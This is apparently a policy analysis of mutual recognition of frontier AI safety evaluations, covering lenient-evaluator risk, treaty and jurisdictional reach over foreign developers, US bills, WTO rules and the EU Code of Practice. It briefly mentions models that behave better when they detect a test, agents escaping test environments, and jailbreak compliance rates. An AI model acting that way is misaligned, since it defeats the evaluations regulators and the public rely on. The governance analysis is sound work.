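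Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW adds that many outlets, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard harness. A regulator comparing two foreign reports could easily make the same mistake.

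These scores measure puzzle solving, so they do not directly show how tests for dangerous abilities would behave. But the way the better settings became known is worrying for safety testing. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that Sol did far better when the harness retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations. OpenAI had good reason to publish this, because a high score on a puzzle test is good publicity. On a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, the developer would prefer a low score, so an evaluator can't count on it to disclose settings that would raise the score.

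### Choosing the lenient evaluator

Even if two evaluators measure the same thing, one may be better at it. Suppose a strict evaluator misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and a lenient one misses 30 per cent. The table shows what share of dangerous models get through under different arrangements. Errors fully overlap when the lenient evaluator misses every dangerous model the strict one misses.

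| Arrangement | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if errors fully overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Strict evaluator only | 10% | 10% |
| Both evaluators must pass the model | 3% | 10% |
| Developer picks one evaluator, and picks the lenient one | 30% | 30% |
| Developer may try both and use either pass | 37% | 30% |

The 3 per cent is 0.1 × 0.3. The 37 per cent is the chance that at least one of the two misses the model, 1 − (0.9 × 0.7).

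A country that used to rely on the strict evaluator therefore triples its risk when it agrees to accept passes from either. This calculation assumes that developers know which evaluator is lenient. They may not know at first, but they could find out by comparing results or testing their own models beforehand. Even if most firms chose the strict evaluator out of pride, the risk would not fall much, because a firm that doubts its own model has the most reason to choose the lenient one.

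*Looking ahead* warns that fragmented approaches raise the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms seek out the most convenient rules. Mutual recognition does not remove this risk if developers can choose their evaluator, because a pass from a lenient evaluator then gives access to every participating market instead of just one.

The benefit of a second test also depends on how different it is from the first. If both evaluators use the same question sets, software and judge model, they will tend to miss the same things. A model that behaves better whenever it notices a test could fool both. Common methods make scores comparable, but they also push the miss rate under double testing from 3 per cent towards 10. Double testing also blocks more harmless models. If each evaluator wrongly fails 5 per cent of them, independently, requiring models to pass both tests blocks almost 10 per cent.

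### Remedies and their price

The easiest remedy is to stop developers from choosing their evaluator. *Looking ahead* suggests that the EU and the UK should agree on who evaluates which systems. If the members of an agreement assigned models to the two evaluators at random, 20 per cent of dangerous models would get through instead of 30. Sending every model to the strict evaluator would reduce that to 10 per cent, but one laboratory may lack the staff, and other members might resent losing their own.

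**Peer review of evaluators.** Members could check one another's laboratories before accepting their results. The most informative check would be to give each laboratory models that the reviewers know to be dangerous, perhaps because they trained them to be, and count how many it misses. This takes a fair number of models, because the lenient evaluator would catch all of five about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), but all of twenty less than one time in a thousand. If an evaluation costs $2m, as in the earlier example, twenty would cost $40m for each laboratory, and members would have to repeat the exercise as models and methods changed.

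Peer review would also be complicated because it is unsettled what evaluators should withhold. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which UK AISI describes as a case for maximum transparency, would still withhold details such as test data on biological weapons or hacking, and effective ways to bypass safeguards. Reviewers would therefore need a confidential channel for these details, which concern the areas where a wrong result matters most.

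**Supplementary tests.** Norway could accept the British report and add its own test where it trusts the British method least. If that test caught half of the dangerous models that a lenient evaluator had missed, the miss rate would fall from 30 to 15 per cent. The extra test would reduce the developer's saving, as in the earlier calculation.

Spot checks are another option, but they achieve less than one might expect. If the strict evaluator retested one model in five, chosen at random, about 25 per cent of dangerous models would still get through. Spot checks are useful mainly because they expose lenient laboratories over time and may make firms that expect them more careful.

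A safeguard clause would let Norway refuse a particular certificate when it has evidence that the model is dangerous. But developers could then no longer be sure that a certificate would get them into the market, and a government could abuse the clause to protect a domestic firm. A country that has stopped testing because it relies on others will also rarely have the evidence it needs to use the clause.

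**Withdrawal of recognition.** Members can stop accepting an evaluator's results if it proves unreliable, but this would probably happen slowly. Suppose the lenient evaluator tests twenty models a year, two of them dangerous. It would miss 0.6 dangerous models a year on average, so the first miss could be expected after about a year and eight months, and someone would still have to notice it. In 2026, METR's results for Sol and ARC Prize's results for its successor came barely three months apart. The model that prompted the withdrawal might therefore be obsolete by the time members acted, and they would still have to decide whether to retest every other model the evaluator had passed.

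Assignment with peer review seems the most worthwhile remedy, because it addresses leniency before any certificate is issued. The other remedies are worth including in an agreement, but I don't expect them to reduce leniency much.

### What this does to demands on outsiders

Members of a recognition agreement may want developers outside it to submit to the common test. They would naturally justify this by saying that the test detects danger no matter who built the model. That justification is weaker if the results depend heavily on how the test is done.

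Suppose developer C, from a non-participating state, has had its closed model tested at home and offers the report to the member states. They could object that the laboratory used a different harness or scored cheating differently. But if they accept each other's reports despite equally large differences, their real objection is that C's home state has not joined. To reject the report for its quality, they would need a standard for laboratories that they also apply to their own.

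C would also have a fair complaint if it failed the common test. A result that would change under another reasonable scoring rule is a weak basis for excluding a firm from several markets at once. C could ask why the members chose that rule, and their agreement on it would not be a sufficient answer because C took no part in that agreement.

None of this gives C a right to go untested. Norway can run its own evaluation, publish the method in advance and apply it equally to Norwegian and foreign firms. It then doesn't matter whether a British laboratory would have reached the same score. A test that misses 10 per cent of dangerous models still catches 90 per cent, and doubt about a model's abilities is usually a reason to test it more. This weakness is a much stronger argument against treating a single failed test as final everywhere than against asking an outsider for access, for a record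 of its own tests, or for a second evaluation when the first is close to the limit. The members don't even need to ask developer D for access, because it publishes its weights and they can download the model and test it themselves.

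## How law reaches developers outside an agreement

Norway can require a test of any model on sale in Norway, whoever built it. A recognition agreement with Britain would add nothing to that power. The general argument runs as follows:

1. A treaty binds only the states that are party to it.
2. A foreign developer is not a party, and if its home state stayed out, no government has accepted the treaty on its behalf.
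3. The developer's duties must therefore come from the law of a state that has jurisdiction over it.
4. Recognition changes how a developer can meet a duty. It does not change who owes the duty.

If this argument is right, mutual recognition alone does not bind developers outside the agreement. It is mostly right, but each step has exceptions, some of which matter in practice.

### What a treaty can do to outsiders

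Articles 34 to 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) govern how a treaty affects states that have not joined it. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the outside state accepts it expressly and in writing. A country could therefore agree to submit its developers to the members' common test without joining the agreement. Under Article 37, the members would then normally need that country's consent to change the obligation, which would be awkward because AI tests go out of date within months.

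Rights are easier to create than obligations. Article 36 presumes that an outside state assents to a right, but a state that uses the right must comply with its conditions. If the members let any country submit its laboratories' reports, provided that the laboratories accept peer review, a country that submits reports has to allow the review, though it can avoid this obligation by not submitting any. This is about as close as treaty law comes to obliging a state because it has benefited.

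Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty rule to become customary law, which also binds states that never signed the treaty. For example, the United States and France never joined the Convention, but its basic rule on outside states binds them as custom. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice looked for practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, included the states most affected, and rested on a belief that the law required it. Recognition of AI evaluations falls far short of this standard, because no two governments seem to practise it for frontier models. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming can also avoid being bound by it.

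All these articles concern states. Treaties don't normally bind firms, but a treaty can sometimes address them directly. Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone do so once the government has published them. If the Netherlands joined an AI treaty with a precise enough duty for developers, a Dutch court might apply that duty, without any further statute, to developer C, which is based outside the participating states and sells access to its closed model inside them. C would still owe the duty only because it does business in the Netherlands and the Dutch constitution gives treaties this effect.

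Treaties more often oblige their members to legislate. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention (1997) requires each party to make it a crime for any person to bribe a foreign official. To comply, the United States extended its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1998 to foreign firms that act on American territory to further a bribe. The United States can therefore prosecute a firm from a country outside the convention. The firm's duty comes from the American statute, but the statute would probably be different without the convention. An AI agreement could affect outsiders in the same way if it obliged its members to require evaluations of every model on their markets.

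The UN Security Council can go further, because almost every state has agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. Resolution 1540 (2004) required all states to adopt laws against non-state actors acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI would bind almost every state, though the United States and China could each veto it. Developers' duties would still come from national law.

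Recognition of rules can change who owes a duty by relieving an insider of one, as it relieved the French liqueur maker in *Cassis de Dijon* of the German alcohol minimum. Outsiders gain no new duty from this, but they may be left with higher costs than their competitors. In the earlier example of four regimes, recognition cuts a developer's testing bill from $8m to $2.9m. If the agreement excluded outsiders' products through a rule of origin, C would still pay the full $8m, which is $5.1m more than its competitors inside the agreement.

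### When a state has jurisdiction over a foreign firm

International law accepts several grounds on which a state may regulate conduct. Three matter most here.

**Territory.** A state may regulate what happens on its soil, including sales by foreign firms. This is enough for most purposes against C.

**Effects.** Many states also regulate conduct abroad that has effects at home. An American appeals court did so in *Alcoa* (1945), after foreign aluminium producers had agreed abroad to restrict their exports to the United States. In a 2017 case about Intel's dealings with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, the EU's Court of Justice accepted a narrower version of this approach, requiring effects in the EU to be foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

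This ground matters most for developer D, which publishes its model's weights from a non-participating state and sells nothing in the participating ones. It is foreseeable that people in Norway will download the model. The harm is less clearly immediate, because someone else has to misuse the model first.

**Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Developer B has refused to sign the participating states' code, but it is based in one of those states, which can regulate it on this ground. C and D are based outside the participating states, so only their home states can use this ground against them.

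### The statutes

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on territory. Under Article 2, it applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Supplying a model free of charge counts if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, and recital 97 lists direct download as one way of placing a model on the market. Article 2 also has an effects rule, which applies when a system runs abroad but people in the EU use its output. A Canadian firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for a French employer could fall under it. That rule covers AI systems and their deployers, so a model's developer is not covered merely because someone abroad used the model to produce something that reached the EU.

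Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market (with an exemption for some open-source models). The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and answers requests from the AI Office. If it believes that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider, for example for refusing to give it access to a model for an evaluation. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Both articles apply whether or not the provider has signed a code or its home state has an agreement with the EU.

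South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, relies more openly on effects, applying to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a domestic agent if it exceeds any of several thresholds, such as a million daily users in the country. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is small for a large developer. The government has promised not to impose any fines during a grace period of at least a year.

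California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses (more than 10²⁶ operations for one model), not by where it is based. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m, which can face a penalty of up to $1m per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, explicitly covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which accompanies a federal bill, groups both laws with Illinois' SB 315 as closely related frontier safety statutes.

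American states have less power over outsiders than countries do. They can regulate products from elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. But a state court can hear a case only if the defendant has enough contact with the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British manufacturer avoided a lawsuit in New Jersey over a machine that had injured a worker there, because it had sold through an American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey in particular. D could make a similar argument about a model that Californians happened to download.

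SB 53 also has a recognition clause. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply by following the federal rules. If it breaks them, it also violates California law. The designation is a small equivalence decision. It gives the developer another way to meet a duty it already owed California, and that duty remains. The clause covers only incident reporting and only federal rules, so a report to the British or EU authorities would not count.

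### Control by the home state

A home state can do much more, as a case from June 2026 shows. Anthropic said US export controls had led to a halt in access to two of its models on 12 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes the models as the company's most advanced.

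No recognition agreement could have prevented this, because recognition removes only barriers set up by the importing state, and this barrier came from the exporting state. Even if the British, French and Canadian governments had all tested the models and accepted each other's results, Anthropic would still have broken American export law by serving their residents.

The United States had power over Anthropic because the company's headquarters, staff and bank accounts were in the country. It didn't need an agreement with other governments or Anthropic's signature. Participating states have the same power over B, but they can get it over C only by persuading C's home government. This is a good reason to prefer an agreement that includes the home states of frontier developers over one with more members but fewer developers.

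A weakness of home-state control is that the home state decides what to use it for. Export law protects the exporting country's interests and may ignore a danger to Norway. It would also come too late for a model like D's once people abroad have downloaded the weights.

### The FRONTIER Act

The United States has no federal statute that requires frontier developers to have their models evaluated. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed comprehensive AI legislation as of 2 December. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees that day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January,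 so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The bill would apply to foreign developers without naming them. It defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. In American law, foreign commerce normally means commerce between the United States and other countries, so C would qualify if it sold access to American customers, but a developer that sells only within its own country would not.

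D is a harder case. Its model would count as a frontier model as soon as people used it in American commerce, and the bill's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification. But D itself would also have to operate in American commerce. A company that publishes weights to attract American business partners probably does. A court could rule either way on a foreign university that published them on its own website.

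**Size thresholds.** Duties increase with size, which the bill measures over the preceding 36 months and together with affiliates.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50m | At least $1bn | Publish and follow a risk framework; annual independent audit; register |
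| Very large | Over $5bn | At least $10bn | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it focuses only on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That fairly describes the top tier, but the lowest tier has no financial minimum, so a small foreign laboratory could enter it with a single large training run.

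The spending test may also treat foreign firms more leniently than the sponsors intended. The FRONTIER Act counts only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". Suppose C earned $6bn over three years and spent $12bn on AI development, of which $9bn went to suppliers and staff in its own country. On a narrow reading, that $9bn is part of neither interstate nor American foreign commerce. C would then have only $3bn of relevant spending and would not need a licensed evaluator. An American firm with the same accounts almost certainly would need one. Regulators might read the phrase more broadly, and the sponsors could easily fix the wording before the bill comes back.

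**Licensed evaluators.** The bill would license evaluators, which it calls independent verification organisations, rather than models. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before operating a frontier model, but it would not need the government's approval. A very large developer would have to give its evaluator access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

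To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The government would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete or if models the evaluator had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The government could also order a further assessment to reproduce earlier findings. These provisions address some of the risk of a lenient evaluator, but developers would still choose their own evaluators.

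The bill has no clause for accepting foreign evaluations. A British company could apply for an American licence, because the bill does not limit licences to American organisations. It could also carry out part of an assessment as a subcontractor to a licensed evaluator. It would then follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the evaluator, which would remain responsible for the result. In either role the company would be doing an American assessment, and a report it had already written for the British government would have no special status.

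**Emergency orders.** The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10m per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

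An order would take effect when the government served it on the developer. It would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted with the developer, and by default it would cover modified versions of the model. The order could therefore reach an American website that hosted D's weights in cooperation with D, even if it could not reach D. It would be harder to apply the order to someone who had downloaded the model earlier and modified it alone, since that person is not acting with D.

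These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would have ruled out the June suspension only if that risk was the government's reason for it. A restriction based on another concern, such as a foreign rival's access to American technology, would fall outside the clause.

### The redraft and the rival bills

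As introduced, the bill would stop American states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. For a foreign developer, the bill would do much of what mutual recognition does, since one set of federal duties would replace several state ones. But it would abolish the overlapping rules, which a national legislature can do within its own country and a group of sovereign countries usually can't.

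Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released an outline under which state laws more protective than the federal law would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

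Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan's version may now be the more likely to pass. Under it, C could face federal duties plus stricter ones in California, so meeting the federal standard would no longer be enough nationwide.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. The senators had published no text by mid-September,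 and the press accounts leave open whether a foreign evaluation could serve as proof. A duty of care would at least make it easier to offer one, because it sets a goal without prescribing a test.

Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Its harm thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours of finding it. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. The draft would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill.

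Requiring a judge's approval makes the largest difference to a foreign developer, because a government might be tempted to use a safety power against a foreign competitor of its own firms. A court that must approve the order first protects the developer better than one that reviews it weeks later, but waiting for approval delays action in an emergency. Anthropic has an interest in whether approval is required, since it would be among the first companies under any of these laws.

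### What outsiders can claim at the WTO

Governments outside a recognition agreement have some claims against it under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Firms cannot bring WTO cases, so C would have to persuade its home government to act, and that government would have to be a WTO member.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, such as a robot or a medical device that contains AI. Under Article 2.7, a member must give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's technical regulations as equivalent, if satisfied that they achieve the aims of its own. Article 6.1 requires members to accept foreign conformity assessment results whenever possible, on a similar condition. Article 6.3 only encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks. In practice, C's home government can demand a hearing and perhaps an explanation, but not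 acceptance, because the importing state judges whether the foreign rules or tests are good enough.

Access to a model over the internet is more likely to count as a service, which falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Under Article VII, if Norway recognises British licences through an agreement, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join that agreement or to negotiate a comparable one. If Norway recognises them unilaterally, through an equivalence decision, it must give any other member an adequate opportunity to show that its own licences should also be recognised. In both cases, Norway may not use recognition to discriminate between countries when it applies its criteria, or as a disguised restriction on trade.

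These are more useful to an outsider than anything in the rules on goods. Suppose Norway accepts reports from a British laboratory that misses 30 per cent of dangerous models, but refuses to look at reports from a laboratory in C's country that misses 10 per cent. C's government would have a strong complaint, though a weak one if Norway had examined the laboratory in C's country and found that it lacked access to the models' reasoning.

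Article VII may not cover every kind of AI approval, however. It concerns criteria for authorising, licensing or certifying the *suppliers* of services. Developer and evaluator licences fit this description, but an approval for one model fits less well because the model is closer to the service than to its supplier. Governments that wanted to avoid Article VII might therefore prefer to recognise approvals of individual models, though the agreement's general rule against discriminating between trading partners could still apply.

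### Collecting the fine

If B is based in France, the case is simple. The AI Act applies to B as soon as it places a model on the EU market, and French authorities can reach its offices and bank accounts.

C and D are the harder cases. Suppose C earns $2bn a year worldwide, including from sales in the EU, South Korea and the United States, and D is a company rather than a university.

| Law | C | D | Maximum fine |
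|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered; needs an EU representative | Covered if publication is part of a commercial activity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Korean AI Basic Act | Covered; needs a Korean agent above the thresholds | Arguably covered through effects on Korean users, whom nobody can easily count | 30m won |
| California SB 53 | Covered | Doubtful without closer ties to California | $1m per violation |
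| New York RAISE Act | Covered from 2027 | Doubtful for the same reason | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Would be covered | Depends on whether D operates in American commerce | $1m per violation per day for most duties |

A fine may be impossible to collect. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The Commission can fine C from Brussels, but it can't send officials to seize C's money in its home country. Courts also commonly refuse to enforce another country's penalties. The EU representative gives the Commission a point of contact but does not solve this problem, because Article 101 allows fines on the provider and not on its representative.

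The case of Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from internet photographs, is a discouraging precedent. The French data protection authority fined it €20m in October 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France. In May 2023 the authority added €5.2m because the company had sent no proof of compliance. Clearview had no establishment in the EU, and when the Dutch authority fined it €30.5m in 2024, the company called the decision unenforceable.

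C is easier to influence than Clearview because it wants to keep its customers. The largest EU fine it could face in this example is $60m, 3 per cent of its turnover. If its European business makes $100m a year in profit, C will probably pay. If the business makes $5m, leaving is cheaper, and threatening a larger fine would not change that. In practice, a state can demand no more from a firm without local assets than the market is worth to that firm. The market is worth almost nothing to D, which earns nothing there.

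A separate agreement from the one on test results could help states collect fines. EU members have had a system for enforcing each other's financial penalties since 2005. If Norway and Britain had such a system for AI, and C had an office in London but nothing in Oslo, Britain could collect Norway's fine from C. The system would make C's existing duty much harder to ignore without adding a new one. This is probably the most effective way for participating states to use mutual recognition against outsiders, but it does not work against a firm with no assets in any of them.

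A state can still regulate the people and companies on its own territory. Norway can forbid Norwegian banks from buying access to an untested model, require payment firms to stop serving C, or order a hosting company in Norway to remove D's weights. Each order binds someone under Norwegian jurisdiction and affects the foreign developer only indirectly. Such orders may work almost as well as a fine against C. They can also slow the spread of D's model in Norway, but D can carry on as before.

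## Firms that decline to sign, and recognition between laboratories

A developer that refuses to sign a voluntary code has the same legal duties as before. Refusing may still put it at a disadvantage, because regulators, courts and customers can use the code to judge firms that never accepted it. The EU is the best place to see how large this disadvantage is, since it has both a binding law for frontier models and a voluntary code that some large developers have refused to sign.

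### The EU's Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out on 10 July 2025. It turns the AI Act's broad duties into specific steps. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few firms whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), firms that sign the safety chapter write a framework for managing risk and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it. The Office supervises these firms' models for the Commission. Signatories also report on each model before releasing it, give independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of their models, including some with minimal safeguards, and promise not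 to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith. Each firm sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about the same model without either breaking the Code.

The Code relaxes some of these steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. This is the closest provision the Code has to recognition, but a firm has to know the earlier model in detail, so it will usually rely on its own past work rather than a rival's.

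The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A year earlier, Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported a higher count. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Commission does not say whether any have.

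Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to *AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm UGGC Avocats. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the Act. Meta can lawfully skip any measures that do go beyond the Act, but if Kaplan is wrong and there are none, it owes the same measures as everyone else.

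xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore accepted the most demanding part of the Code and has to show some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

### What a refuser has to show

Developer B, which is based in a participating state and has refused to sign the Code, must demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, in which the firm compares its measures with those in the Code. B would therefore have to explain its departures from the Code, but these are not in themselves breaches. For example, B might pay one laboratory for a much deeper test instead of giving many evaluators free access, and argue that this satisfies the Act.

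According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, a firm that declines to sign the Code of Practice may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. For signatories, the Commission will concentrate on whether they follow the Code, and it may lower a fine in light of the commitments they have carried out.

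Signing gives developer A less protection than some lawyers suggest. UGGC Avocats write that a signatory should benefit from a presumption of compliance, but the guidelines reserve that presumption for firms that follow harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission could therefore find that A had broken the Act even if A followed the whole Code.

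Whether refusing to sign is worthwhile depends largely on how often the AI Office requests information. Suppose that the Code's extra measures would cost B $4m a year, a gap analysis costs $1m and each additional request costs $0.5m to answer. Refusing is cheaper if B receives fewer than six additional requests a year. The AI Office could therefore put considerable pressure on B without fining it. But the AI Office says it asks non-signatories for more information because it knows less about them, so B could probably avoid some requests by volunteering information. B could also challenge requests that served only to punish it.

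### The first requests for information

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests by 26 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says the AI Office expected firms by then to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way.

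One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said it had written to all the main AI companies and all had replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, Mondaq reports. Chinese companies were among those that received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

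The Commission chose that second group based on what the firms had failed to do, so it could have included a signatory with no summary. But firms that refuse the Code are probably less likely to have been talking to the AI Office, so they may still be overrepresented in the group.

The most pointed questions known so far went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole Code. On 6 November the AI Office asked them how many times their agents had escaped from test environments and which of these incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

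The Commission does not appear to have acted against any firm for refusing to sign the Code. It would have no legal basis to do so, since the Code is voluntary. Four months is too short to tell whether refusers get harsher treatment in other ways.

Meta may provide the first real test. In October it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, though it published no benchmarks. A model as capable as Meta claims would almost certainly count as a systemic risk under the Act, so if Meta offers it in the EU, it will have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not it signs or publishes the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, argues that Meta's duties in Europe depend on whether it publishes the weights, because the Act exempts genuinely open models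 from some documentation. That probably matters little here because, as Arab48 points out, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

No equivalent federal law backs American developers' voluntary commitments. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the government institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to major new models before and after release, for testing and joint research. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework under which the federal government could spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks. Newsday reports that participation is voluntary.

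A firm neither gains a licence by taking part nor loses one by declining. A firm that declines may not know exactly what it has declined. In September the advocacy group ARI and its allies were still urging the White House to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). B could hardly carry out a gap analysis against a confidential text.

CAISI can also test models without an agreement. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that the most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. CAISI could do this because DeepSeek publishes its weights. It could test a closed model from B after release by buying access like any customer, but it would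 see less than it does under an agreement.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump unveiled on 29 September 2026, covers a company's internal controls. Its six corporate signatories commit to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that monitoring, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Executives from several other companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

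| Company | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed in full | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta, Nvidia | Not signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Signed in full | Not signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed |

Meta's choices are consistent with its complaint about the Code. The Accord leaves signatories to work out standards among themselves, while the Code gives a regulator a detailed text to check companies against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also creates no common auditor or single testing method. Meta's auditor could therefore pass a model that Google's auditor would fail, and neither company has agreed to act on the other's audit findings.

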